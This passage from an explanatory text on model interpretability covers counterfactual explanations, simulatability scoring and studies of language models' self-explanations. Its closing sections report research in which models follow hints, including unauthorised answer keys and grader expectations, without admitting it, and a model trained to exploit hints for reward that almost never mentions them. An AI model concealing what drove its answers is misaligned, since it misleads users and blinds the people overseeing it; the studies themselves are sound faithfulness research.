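### Changing an entry and changing a fact

The applicant from earlier has low income, high debt and no guarantor. If we raise only her income entry, network A still refuses the loan, because the debt cancels the income. But if she actually earned more and used the money to pay off her debt, both entries would change and network A would approve the loan. She could ask three different questions about her income, and they have different answers.

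| Question | What changes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would the decision differ if the form gave a high income? | The income entry alone | No |
| Would the decision differ if I earned more? | Income, and debt as a result | Yes |
| Would I be more likely to repay if I earned more? | Her life, with no model involved | Network A alone can't tell us |

The first answer depends only on the model, so it holds wherever the bank uses it. The second also depends on how income affects debt among the bank's customers. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) criticises counterfactual methods for ignoring such effects, and splits the total effect of an input into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other inputs. The split is awkward for this applicant because the higher income and the repayment would change the decision only together.

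Confusion about which changes count has affected widely used methods, including SHAP. To score an input, SHAP needs the model's average output when some inputs are fixed and the others vary. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes two ways to calculate this average. We can *set* the chosen inputs and let the others vary as they do in the whole population, or we can average only over people in whom we *observe* those values.

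Their example has the same structure as the bank whose rich customers all own cars. Suppose that half of the customers are rich, that only they own cars, and that the model approves anyone with a high income and ignores the car entry. The approval rate is 1 among car owners and 1/2 overall, so the method based on observation gives a rich applicant's car and income a score of 1/4 each. If we set the car entry instead, the approval rate stays at 1/2, so the car scores 0 and the income 1/2.

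Janzing and colleagues conclude that setting the input values is correct. The theory behind SHAP had called for the average based on observing those values, and its software used the average based on setting them only as an approximation. Other researchers had therefore tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues think these attempts made it worse. They use separate variables for an applicant's real features and for the numbers that enter the algorithm. Intervening on the numbers requires no knowledge of how the real features affect one another.

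People often describe this choice as one between being "true to the model" and being "true to the data", after the title of a 2020 paper by Hugh Chen and colleagues. The car's score of 1/4 is true to the data because owning a car is correlated with approval. But neither buying a car nor changing the car entry would get anyone a loan. On the causal definition, then, the score does not explain the approval, just as a flagpole's shadow does not explain its height. Being true to the data in this sense is also different from letting a change to one input affect others, as when a higher income pays off a debt.

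A model's behaviour can sometimes help to answer the third question in the table, which concerns repayment. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, by Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie, discusses the conditions. Setting one input and averaging the model's output over the other inputs as they occur in the data uses the same formula that statisticians use to correct for common causes. The result can therefore estimate a real effect if the model predicts well and we know enough about the subject to draw a causal diagram. Zhao and Hastie also ask for suitable ways of plotting the result. The diagram has to show that the other inputs account for the common causes of the changed input and the outcome, and that none of them is an effect of the changed input. The loan example fails this last condition because debt depends on income, so the calculation would miss any effect that a higher income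 has on repayment by reducing debt.

### A benchmark in which effects follow

When people test a model for discrimination, it can matter a great deal whether changing one input also changes the inputs it affects. A hiring model might ignore gender but respond to work experience, which may depend on gender. Changing only the gender on a CV would then leave the model's output the same, and the test would miss any effect gender has through work experience.

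In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such cases by writing the causal model themselves. It has three datasets, in which a model predicts a nurse's risk of violence at work from an interview, a disease from a forum post, or an applicant's quality from a personal statement. Each dataset has at least eight concepts linked by equations. In the hiring data, for example, gender affects the applicant's quality only through other concepts such as education and work experience. The language model GPT-4o turns each set of concept values into a text, following a template and a short description of the supposed author.

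To change a concept, Toker and colleagues set it to a new value, keep the template, the author and all random terms in the equations fixed, and recalculate everything that depends on the concept. GPT-4o then writes the new text with its random choices switched off to avoid introducing other differences. The test sets contain 3,247 pairs of original and changed texts.

They used these pairs to test eight explanation methods on five models, none newer than 2024. They measured the error used in CEBaB and also *order-faithfulness*, which is how often a method correctly identifies which of two concept changes has the larger effect on each output. The table gives average results for four of the methods.

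| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Order-faithfulness (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Find a similar text, judged by a model trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Find a text with similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Ask a language model to edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the model's activations (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Editing by a language model did better than the matching methods on CEBaB but worse than all of them here, with order-faithfulness at about chance level. Toker and colleagues suggest that it had an advantage on CEBaB because language models edit a text much as CEBaB's crowdworkers did, by changing as little as possible. That similarity no longer helps when the correct answer includes everything that follows from a change.

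If they are right, the ranking of explanation methods depends on which changes count. But the comparison may favor the matching methods, because they choose from texts that the same equations and the same language model produced, an advantage they might not have with real CVs. The language model was also asked to allow for effects on other concepts, so its poor result can't be due simply to holding them fixed. The best method had an error of 0.16 for DeBERTa-v3, which was trained on these data, and 0.48 for GPT-4o, which was not.

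Toker and colleagues also measured how strongly each model responds to demographic concepts. In the hiring data, GPT-4o's predictions changed by 0.417 on average when race changed, compared with 0.636 for the true effect in the equations. For age, the figures were 0.355 and 0.913. They attribute the weak response to training that developers add to make models less biased, a possible explanation that they did not test. There was also no reason to expect GPT-4o to reproduce the invented equations, since they neither trained it to make these predictions nor showed it the causal diagram. In the data on violence at work, GPT-4o responded to race more strongly than any other model, at 0.724 against a true effect of 0.484.

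### When the records can't settle the answer

Toker and colleagues knew what follows from each change because they wrote the equations, but a bank usually has only its records. In *From Black-box to Causal-box* (NeurIPS 2025), Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim ask when records are enough to work out how a predictor would have answered if some fact had been different.

Under one definition, a class of models is *causally interpretable* for a question if any two models in the class that agree on all observable data also agree on the answer. A "model" here includes both the predictor and the process that generates the data. The definition requires only that the data determine the answer, so a class could satisfy it even if its predictors were far too complicated for anyone to understand.

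Black-box predictors, which work directly from an image, provably never satisfy the definition for questions about changed features. For example, suppose two predictors judge whether a face in a photograph is attractive. Whatever made the person smile also left some other trace in the photograph, and the smile and the trace always occur together. One predictor responds to the smile and the other to the trace. They give the same answer for every photograph ever taken, but if this person had not smiled, only the first would have changed its answer.

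Hwang and colleagues show that a *concept-based predictor*, which works from recognisable features such as smiling, gender and high cheekbones instead of pixels, can also have this problem. It can fail because smiling raises the cheekbones, and the data don't determine by how much in a particular face. Hwang and colleagues describe two processes that produce identical data but differ in the probability that a smiling person with high cheekbones would still have them without the smile. The probability is 0.5 in one process and 0.3 in the other (they give the second as 0.2, but their equations imply 0.3).

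The same thing can happen to network A, which is a concept-based predictor. In each of two imaginary towns, half of the people have a high income, and half of each income group has high debt. In the first town, income has no effect on debt. In the second, a higher income would lead everyone with high debt to pay it off and everyone with low debt to take out a mortgage. The records of the two towns look the same. If the applicant with low income, high debt and no guarantor had earned more, network A would still have refused her in the first town but would have approved her in the second. Even though we know everything about the network, we can't work out from it whether she would have been approved.

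Anyone who can run a network can still test changes to its input exactly. We can set network A's income entry to 1 and read off the decision in either town. The result of Hwang and colleagues applies when we change a fact and don't know which inputs would change with it. If we could photograph the same person without the smile, we could run the black-box predictor on the new photograph and see its prediction.

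They avoid this problem by restricting which features the predictor uses. They prove that the data determine the answer for a changed feature exactly when the predictor uses only that feature and features it does not affect. Changing the feature's value in the input then has the same result as changing the feature in the world, because no other input would change in response. To answer questions about smiling, the predictor may use smiling and gender but not cheekbones, which smiling affects. We only need to know which features smiling affects, not the whole causal diagram, and there is always one largest set of permitted features.

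To answer questions about income in the second town, a bank would have to drop the debt entry, which would make its predictor less accurate. If all eight applicants are equally common, the best remaining rule is to lend to anyone with a high income or a guarantor, which agrees with network A in seven cases out of eight. Hwang and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. Adding features to a predictor can never increase the set of questions it can be used to answer, and using it to answer more questions can only reduce the features it may include.

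In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) propose a different design, which arranges the concepts according to a model of their real causes and effects. They report that it responds better to interventions than ordinary concept-based predictors without losing accuracy. But it requires a causal model of the real world, and two such models can fit the same records and still give different results for the applicant's debt.

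Hwang and colleagues tested their design on 60,000 images of coloured digits for which they knew the correct answers. Some images had a bar at the top, and the digit affected whether it appeared. A predictor that used the digit, colour and bar was the most accurate, but its estimated answers about a different digit were badly wrong. One that used only the digit and colour was somewhat less accurate, but its estimated answers were correct. They also applied the method to photographs of celebrities, where their predictor rated people as more attractive if they had smiled. They note that this agrees with common sense, but nobody can observe how the same faces would have looked at that moment with a smile, so the agreement shows only that the answer is plausible.

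## Scoring an explanation by the predictions it makes possible

If an explanation is information about what a model would output for changed inputs, we can test whether someone has received it by asking them to predict those outputs. A clerk who has learned something from the explanation of one loan decision should predict network A's decisions about similar applicants better than before. Unlike the usable-information formula, this test shows how a real reader uses the evidence.

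### How the test works

The test needs a model and a *simulator*, a person or another model who tries to predict the first model's outputs.

1. The model answers a question and writes an explanation of its answer.
2. The experimenter chooses a counterfactual input.
3. The simulator sees the question, the model's answer and the counterfactual input, and predicts what the model will answer this time.
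4. The simulator reads the explanation and predicts again.
5. The experimenter runs the model on the counterfactual input and checks both predictions.

*Counterfactual simulatability* is how well a simulator who has seen the explanation predicts the model's outputs on counterfactual inputs. (Lipton used "simulatability" for something more demanding, the ability to work through the model's whole calculation.) The *simulatability gain* is the simulator's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. The subtraction is necessary because simulators can often predict well without an explanation. If a model's output is yes for 90% of questions, a simulator that always predicts yes is 90% accurate.

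A simulator who starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points, while one who starts at 50% can gain 50. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A score of 1 means the simulator predicted perfectly after reading the explanation, 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it made the predictions worse.

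This is a test of *counterfactual simulation*. In *forward simulation*, the simulator receives an input and an explanation and predicts the output for that same input. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed both tests in 2017. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that the forward test is often trivial because many explanations reveal the output. They changed it so that people study explanations of some examples and then predict the model's outputs for others. This version measures what people have learned about the model in general. The counterfactual test is closer to the causal definition because it requires predicting how one particular output would have changed.

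### Scoring an explanation of a loan

Network A approves the applicant with high income, low debt and no guarantor (1,0,0). Suppose the bank explains, "We approved your loan because of your high income and low debt." A simulator takes this as the whole rule and predicts that the bank will approve exactly those applicants who have both. Without the explanation, the simulator has only this one approval to work from, and predicts approval for everyone else.

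| Changed inputs tested | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature changed (3 applicants) | 1/3 | 3/3 | 1 |
| One or two features changed (6 applicants) | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| All other applicants (7) | 4/7 | 4/7 | 0 |

If only one feature changes, the explanation leads the simulator to the right prediction every time, because a low income or a high debt leads to a refusal and adding a guarantor changes nothing. Across all seven other applicants, the explanation corrects the simulator's three mistakes about refusals but introduces three new ones, because the simulator now predicts refusals for people whose guarantor is enough for approval. If the bank adds "or a guarantor" to the explanation, the simulator gets all seven right and the score is 1 in every row.

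The same sentence can therefore score anything from 0 to 1, depending on which changed inputs the experimenter chooses. The score also depends on how the simulator interprets the sentence. Suppose the simulator takes the bank to mean only that high income and low debt were enough. This reading is true for all applicants, but it determines the decision in only one new case, that of an otherwise identical applicant with a guarantor. The simulator already expected an approval there, so the gain is 0 in every row. On single changes, this more cautious and entirely true reading scores worse than the reading that is false for three applicants.

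The normalized score is undefined for the applicant with a high income, low debt and a guarantor (1,0,1). No single change alters this approval, so a simulator who predicts no change is right all three times, and the formula divides by zero. If the simulator took the explanation "high income and low debt" as the whole rule, their accuracy would fall to 1/3. Researchers avoid the division by zero by averaging over many inputs before applying the formula, but Mayne and colleagues note that the score becomes unreliable when simulators do very well without explanations.

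### Tests with students, and the first tests of language models

Hase and Bansal ran what they describe as the first tests to isolate the effect of explanations on people's ability to predict a model's output. They recruited 32 undergraduates, excluded three, and collected 2,166 predictions from the other 29. The students predicted the outputs of models that judged whether an excerpt from a film review was positive, and of models that used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

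Each student worked with one of five kinds of explanation at a time:

- LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs around the input and shows the weights of the main features.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model will very probably make the same prediction.
- Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that ends in the opposite prediction.
- Prototype shows the most similar known case and the features that matter to the similarity.
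- Composite combines the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output for an altered input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. Hase and Bansal made sure the model was wrong on half of the inputs, so students couldn't succeed just by working out the correct answer.

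LIME raised accuracy on the census data from 70.7% to 82.0%, and Prototype raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests from 63.1% to 72.7%. No other improvement was statistically significant. Even these two results are uncertain, because the margins of error were almost as large as the gains and Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons. If no explanation helped, about one of the 20 would still appear significant by chance, on average.

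The students also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not indicate whether a student would correctly predict the system's output for the altered input. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A weak relationship is still possible, but these results don't support using ratings in place of a prediction test.

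One of the failures resembles the loan example. The model judged a sentence about a "bittersweet" film to be positive, and Anchor gave that word alone as the condition for the prediction. The altered sentence called the film "teary", among other changes, and the model judged it to be negative. Anchor's rule covers only sentences that contain "bittersweet", so it gave students no information about the altered one. With all the methods together, only 7 of the students' 13 predictions for this sentence were correct. Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations need to distinguish factors that were sufficient for an output from those that were necessary.

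Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied counterfactual simulation to the explanations that language models write for their own answers. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader will expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it isn't. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it gave a false idea of how GPT-4 would answer a related question.

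For each explanation, language models wrote several related questions, and simulators decided whether the explanation implied an answer to each. *Precision* is the share of those implied answers that the model gave. *Generality* is one minus the average similarity of the questions that have an implied answer, so an explanation that covers more varied questions scores higher. In the loan example, "high income and low debt were enough" implies one other decision and has a precision of 1. If the same words are read as the whole rule, they imply all seven decisions and have a precision of 4/7.

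On yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, and GPT-3.5's about 77%. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between explanations written before the answer, as a *chain of thought*, and explanations written after it, though they had expected the first kind to do better. Precision was almost unrelated to how convincing people found an explanation (a correlation of 0.01, compared with 0.39 between different people's ratings). To check the measure, they made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

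We can't tell from these figures how much the explanations helped, because Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well simulators predicted the same answers without them. For example, a precision of 80% could be a large improvement or no improvement at all.

### What models' own explanations add

Mayne and colleagues included this baseline and tested 18 language models, from small open models to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In seven datasets, the models had to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee was likely to leave, or whom a vehicle should hit in a moral dilemma. They took counterfactual inputs from the same datasets, choosing cases that differed from the original in at most two features, whereas earlier studies had mostly inserted words or had language models edit the text. This gave 7,000 pairs. Five language models acted as simulators.

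The explanations helped simulators predict all 18 models. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the simulators' errors. The normalized gain varied far more between tasks than between most models, from 6% on the moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family wrote more useful explanations than smaller ones, but Mayne and colleagues found no such trend among the commercial models.

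Nobody could score 100%, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues ran two of the models repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal simulator who always predicts the most likely answer. This simulator would score 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, while the measured scores were 36% and 35%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100% for Qwen and a seventh for Gemma.

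Simulators might also benefit from any sensible text about heart disease, whether or not it reflects how this model made its judgement. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family.

| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another family's explanations | Difference (points) |
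|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations were more useful in every family, by more than chance would explain. Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Most of the models write out reasoning before they answer and could draw on it when they explain. The Gemma 3 models don't write out reasoning first, but their own explanations were also more useful.

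However, the advantage is small. About nine tenths of the gain remained when a different model wrote the explanation, so simulators seem to have learned mostly how language models in general judge such cases. The experiment also doesn't establish Mayne and colleagues' conclusion that self-explanations contain information nobody could derive from the model's inputs and outputs. Each substitute explanation came from a model that merely agreed with the original on one question. A model that had been given hundreds of the original's answers might have explained them better.

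Explanations can improve predictions on average even if many of them are harmful. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if it leads all five simulators to the wrong prediction. Among the ten models for which they give figures, this happened in 6% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that its principle was not to take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, this principle still implied continuing, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men.

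The income data don't fit the pattern this case suggests, that models misreport their reasons when the real ones would be embarrassing. Highly misleading explanations were no more common when a person's sex, race or age had changed than when it had not, but they were roughly one and a half times as common when the level of education had changed. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the features that matter to the task.

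### Comparing questions and kinds of explanation

The simulators in that study were all language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth also tested people, and found that explanations improved the predictions of both people and language models. They used the same kind of yes-or-no questions as Chen and colleagues and changed them in several controlled ways, such as turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?", replacing a key term, or adding a relevant fact.

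The gain in accuracy depended on the type of change and on the simulator. Of the two language models used as simulators, the weaker improved by about 0.30 on average and the stronger by about 0.15. When the changed question contained an added fact, the stronger simulator was already right 63% of the time without an explanation, compared with 41% for the weaker one, and had less room to improve.

An accuracy of 41% is worse than tossing a coin. The likely reason is that simulators could decline to guess, since Hong and Roth report separately how often simulators guessed. If so, an explanation could raise accuracy just by making simulators more willing to answer, which may account for part of the gain.

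*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026), by the same researchers, compares feature attributions with the explanations that models write. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about a passage. An attribution method found the parts of the passage that most influenced each answer, and a template turned them into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions.

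| Explanation | Gain in the three models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and tokens | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential token | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A single token out of context was useless. The plain template with the most influential sentence was far more useful than the version a language model had polished for fluency. The large advantage of the chain of thought is harder to interpret, since neither Chen and colleagues nor the January study found one. Asking another question about the same passage also changes the input much more than changing the age or cholesterol level in a patient's record.

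Distant questions like these may test something other than the explanation. Mayne and colleagues take an example from Chen and colleagues' study in which a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation shows that the model compares weights, but to predict the answer, a simulator also needs the weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

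Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, found little benefit from fluent prose in a different setting. They calculated Shapley values for a model's forecasts of a household's electricity consumption and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 describe those values in prose. The same two language models then acted as simulators, predicting whether a forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same if its three most influential inputs changed. They were right 53% of the time with the Shapley values alone and 58% with the prose as well, a difference that was not significant.

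In a separate task, simulators judged how large the forecast's error was, and a prose description of the wrong week raised their confidence nearly as much as a description of the right one. Lukassen and colleagues also fed the forecasting model distorted consumption figures. Simulators recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without prose, but only 15% with it. These results measure what prose adds for a reader who already has the scores, and 60 weeks of test data are too few to rule out a modest benefit. They do show that an explanation can make a reader more confident without improving the reader's predictions.

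### Explanations that leak the answer

A simulator can score well simply because the explanation states the output. Given "The answer is yes because the facts support it", a simulator can easily pass a forward test without learning anything about the model. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a score for how much an explanation helps an observer, controlling for how much it reveals the output.

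Counterfactual simulation avoids this problem because the simulator sees the original answer both with and without the explanation. But an explanation can also reveal the answer to the changed question. In one example from the June study, the changed question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought already included the observation that the passage doesn't mention such an office. With this explanation, the simulator switched from inventing a date to correctly predicting that the model would give no answer.

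On the causal definition, this is not obviously a fault. "With a guarantor, we would have approved you" also states the answer for a changed input, and it is a good explanation of a refusal. But a test with only one changed input can't distinguish a statement that covers that input alone from one that covers many. Experimenters can therefore test each explanation on several changed inputs. They can also check whether what is learned from an explanation carries over to new questions. Hong and Roth trained small models to imitate the models they were studying, and the chain of thought was the only kind of explanation that consistently improved the imitation. They argue that leaked answers alone are unlikely to produce this result.

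A less obvious kind of leakage arises when experimenters hide the meaning of the answers. If a model sorts biographies by profession, the experimenter may replace "surgeon" with "Class_0" to stop simulators from relying on their own knowledge. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues tested an "explanation" that only matched each hidden label to its class name. It scored higher than every real concept-based method in the comparison, although it contained no information about how the model classifies biographies. They recommend including such a baseline whenever labels are hidden, so that readers can see how much of a score could come from leakage.

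### Simulators that ignore the explanation

When the labels are visible, a simulator may not need the explanation. A language model can judge whether a review is positive, and may predict that the model being explained will agree. Poché and colleagues found strong signs of this shortcut in forward tests of text classifiers. They chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong half of the time. A simulator that always gave the correct label would therefore score 0.5. Yet on several datasets, simulators that knew only the task and the names of the classes scored above 0.7. They must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because they tended to make the same ones.

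Explanations raised these scores only slightly, whether they were concepts, attributions or written reasons. Sometimes their content made no difference to the score. For example, one method explained the class "dentist" with words such as "Ph.D." and "Professor", another with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", and both had the same average score on the biographies. Telling simulators to imitate the classifier generally made the scores worse.

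This is a serious objection to scoring explanations by raw accuracy, which could mostly measure how similar two models are. It has less force against the simulatability gain, because a simulator that ignores the explanation makes the same predictions with and without it, so the gain is 0. Ignoring an explanation can therefore hide its value, but it can't produce the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured. A gain near 0 could mean either that the explanation contained nothing useful or that the simulator didn't use it.

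Poché and colleagues suggest testing more often on the model's mistakes, and on new or difficult tasks that simulators can't solve from their own knowledge. In their experiments, the clearest gains occurred when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. The simulators they tested had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so more capable ones might make better use of explanations.

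### Scores that depend on the simulator

The January study's weaker simulator gained twice as much from the same explanations as its stronger one, which makes it hard to say how good the explanations were. Measuring each gain as the share of errors removed might reduce this difference. For example, a rise in accuracy from 0.40 to 0.70 and a rise from 0.70 to 0.85 both remove half of the errors. But this can't remove every difference between simulators, because one of the four in Poché and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B, reversed the pattern of small gains that the other three showed.

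If an explanation has to be usable by its recipient, we should expect its score to depend somewhat on the simulator, so every score is relative to some kind of reader. Mayne and colleagues averaged over five simulators and reached the same conclusions when they varied the group, so one unusual simulator is unlikely to have produced their result.

More practically, language models may be poor substitutes for the people who will read the explanations. Chen and colleagues compared the two on yes-or-no questions, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4 agreed with human simulators about as well (0.49) as they agreed with one another (0.50), while GPT-3.5 agreed with them less well (0.34). The GPT-4 result is encouraging, but the human score shows how often people disagree about what an explanation implies. For example, they disagreed about whether an explanation comparing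 the lifespans of monkeys and humans also implied how the model would compare turtles with sharks. A bank that wants to know whether its letters inform applicants should therefore test them on applicants.

### Whether a useful explanation must be faithful

Hase claims in his slides that if an explanation improves simulatability, it reveals the causal chains behind the model's behaviour and is faithful. But a faithful explanation doesn't always improve simulatability, since a model's weights are faithful to it but don't help a human simulate it.

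Hase's implication is plausible in a weaker form. If simulators consistently predict better after reading an explanation, they must have learned something true about how the model responds to changes, but part of the explanation can still be false. Suppose the bank tells the applicant with high income, low debt and no guarantor, "We approved your loan because of your high income, and your debt played no part." A simulator who believes this predicts two of the three single-feature changes correctly instead of one, so the normalized gain is 1/2, even though the statement about debt is false. A positive score shows that the explanation corrected more predictions than it spoiled, and we have to look at the individual predictions to find the false part.

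An explanation can be faithful to a model's decisions without being faithful to the procedure that produces them. The scheme of 1, −1 and 2 points predicts all of network A's decisions, so it gets a perfect score even though network A doesn't compute its decisions that way. Hong and Roth therefore treat faithfulness to the model's procedure as a separate quality that their test doesn't measure.

An average score may be the wrong measure for someone who relies on explanations to detect dangerous behaviour. A model could describe its reasons accurately in 99 cases out of 100 and misreport them in the one case where its behaviour was dangerous, and its score would hardly change. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. They also leave open whether models that explain themselves well on harmless tasks would still do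 so if they had an incentive to conceal their reasoning.

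## Testing language models' explanations of themselves

An average score can hide a rare but important omission, but researchers can also look for omissions directly. They change one part of a prompt and, if the model's answer changes, check whether its explanation mentions that part. Often they add a *cue*, a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", to see whether it sways the model's answer and whether its explanation mentions the cue's influence.

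Suppose the bank replaces network A with a language model, and a branch manager adds a note recommending approval to one application. The model approves the loan with the note and refuses it without the note. If its explanation cites the applicant's income and never mentions the note, the explanation leaves out something we know changed the decision.

### Naming a cause and predicting an answer

A cue test needs only a reader who can tell whether the explanation mentions the cue, not a simulator. But naming a factor is easier than conveying its effect. Network A refuses the applicant with high income, high debt and no guarantor. The explanation "We considered your income, your debt and your lack of a guarantor" names both factors that could have changed this decision, so it passes the test whichever one we change. However, the applicant can't tell from it that low debt would have been enough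 for approval, a problem that a simulator's wrong predictions would reveal.

Scoring by prediction has a different weakness, which is that it can miss the effect of inputs the experimenter doesn't change. If the experimenter changes only the income, debt and guarantor entries, simulators may predict the model's output very well, and nobody will discover that the manager's note mattered.

Cue tests usually count only the cases in which the cue changed the answer, so they miss explanations that attribute the answer to a cue that had no effect. They also miss overdetermined answers, such as an approval for which either the note or a guarantor would have been enough.

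### Hints that models follow without mentioning

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to show that large language models' explanations can misstate the reasons for their answers. Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as a statement attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons. In another experiment, described in *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), Turpin and colleagues took ambiguous questions about two people from a test of social bias and added weak evidence about each person. Models sometimes cited this evidence to justify a choice that depended on a social bias.

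In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers reported a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the researchers put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space is unlikely to explain the omissions. A model that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

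Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and similar hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The share of cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to the model's size. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the figure rose because his hints were more explicit, his definition of an acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed since the earlier study.

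The definition matters. Young scored the same 10,276 cases in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought depended on the hint. In the second, a program searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an admission, and a panel of three language models judged the remaining cases.

| Hint | Admission, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Admission, phrase search and panel |
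|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in a previous conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that an automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

When the hint is a professor's opinion, models conceal it almost half of the time by the stricter standard, but hardly ever by the phrase search. The gap is probably because a model can write "The professor believes it is B, but let me check" and then give independent-sounding grounds for B. The phrase search counts this as an admission, although a reader would conclude that the professor made no difference. Under the causal definition, the stricter standard is correct, because an explanation has to convey that the answer would have been different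 without the hint.

Young ran each prompt only once, so some answers may have changed by chance, and an explanation that doesn't mention the hint is correct if the hint had no effect. But between a fifth and almost half of answers changed with the hints, depending on the model, which seems too many for chance to explain most of them.

Test results also depend on which text we treat as the explanation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the answer, the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the final answer did not. The reverse happened in 0.5% of cases. Young found a similar gap and suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. However, his prompts told the models to select exactly one option, so the final answers might not have included any reasons. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer does not see the hint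 acknowledged.

Chains of thought can be useful even if models rarely admit that hints influenced them. Researchers choose hints that they expect to sway a model improperly, and a model that doesn't mention a professor's influence could still accurately describe how it weighs the symptoms in a medical question. Explanations can therefore usually help simulators, as Mayne and colleagues found, even if they often omit hints. But if a chain of thought mentions no improper influences, a reader can't take that as evidence that there were none.

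### Measuring every concept in a question

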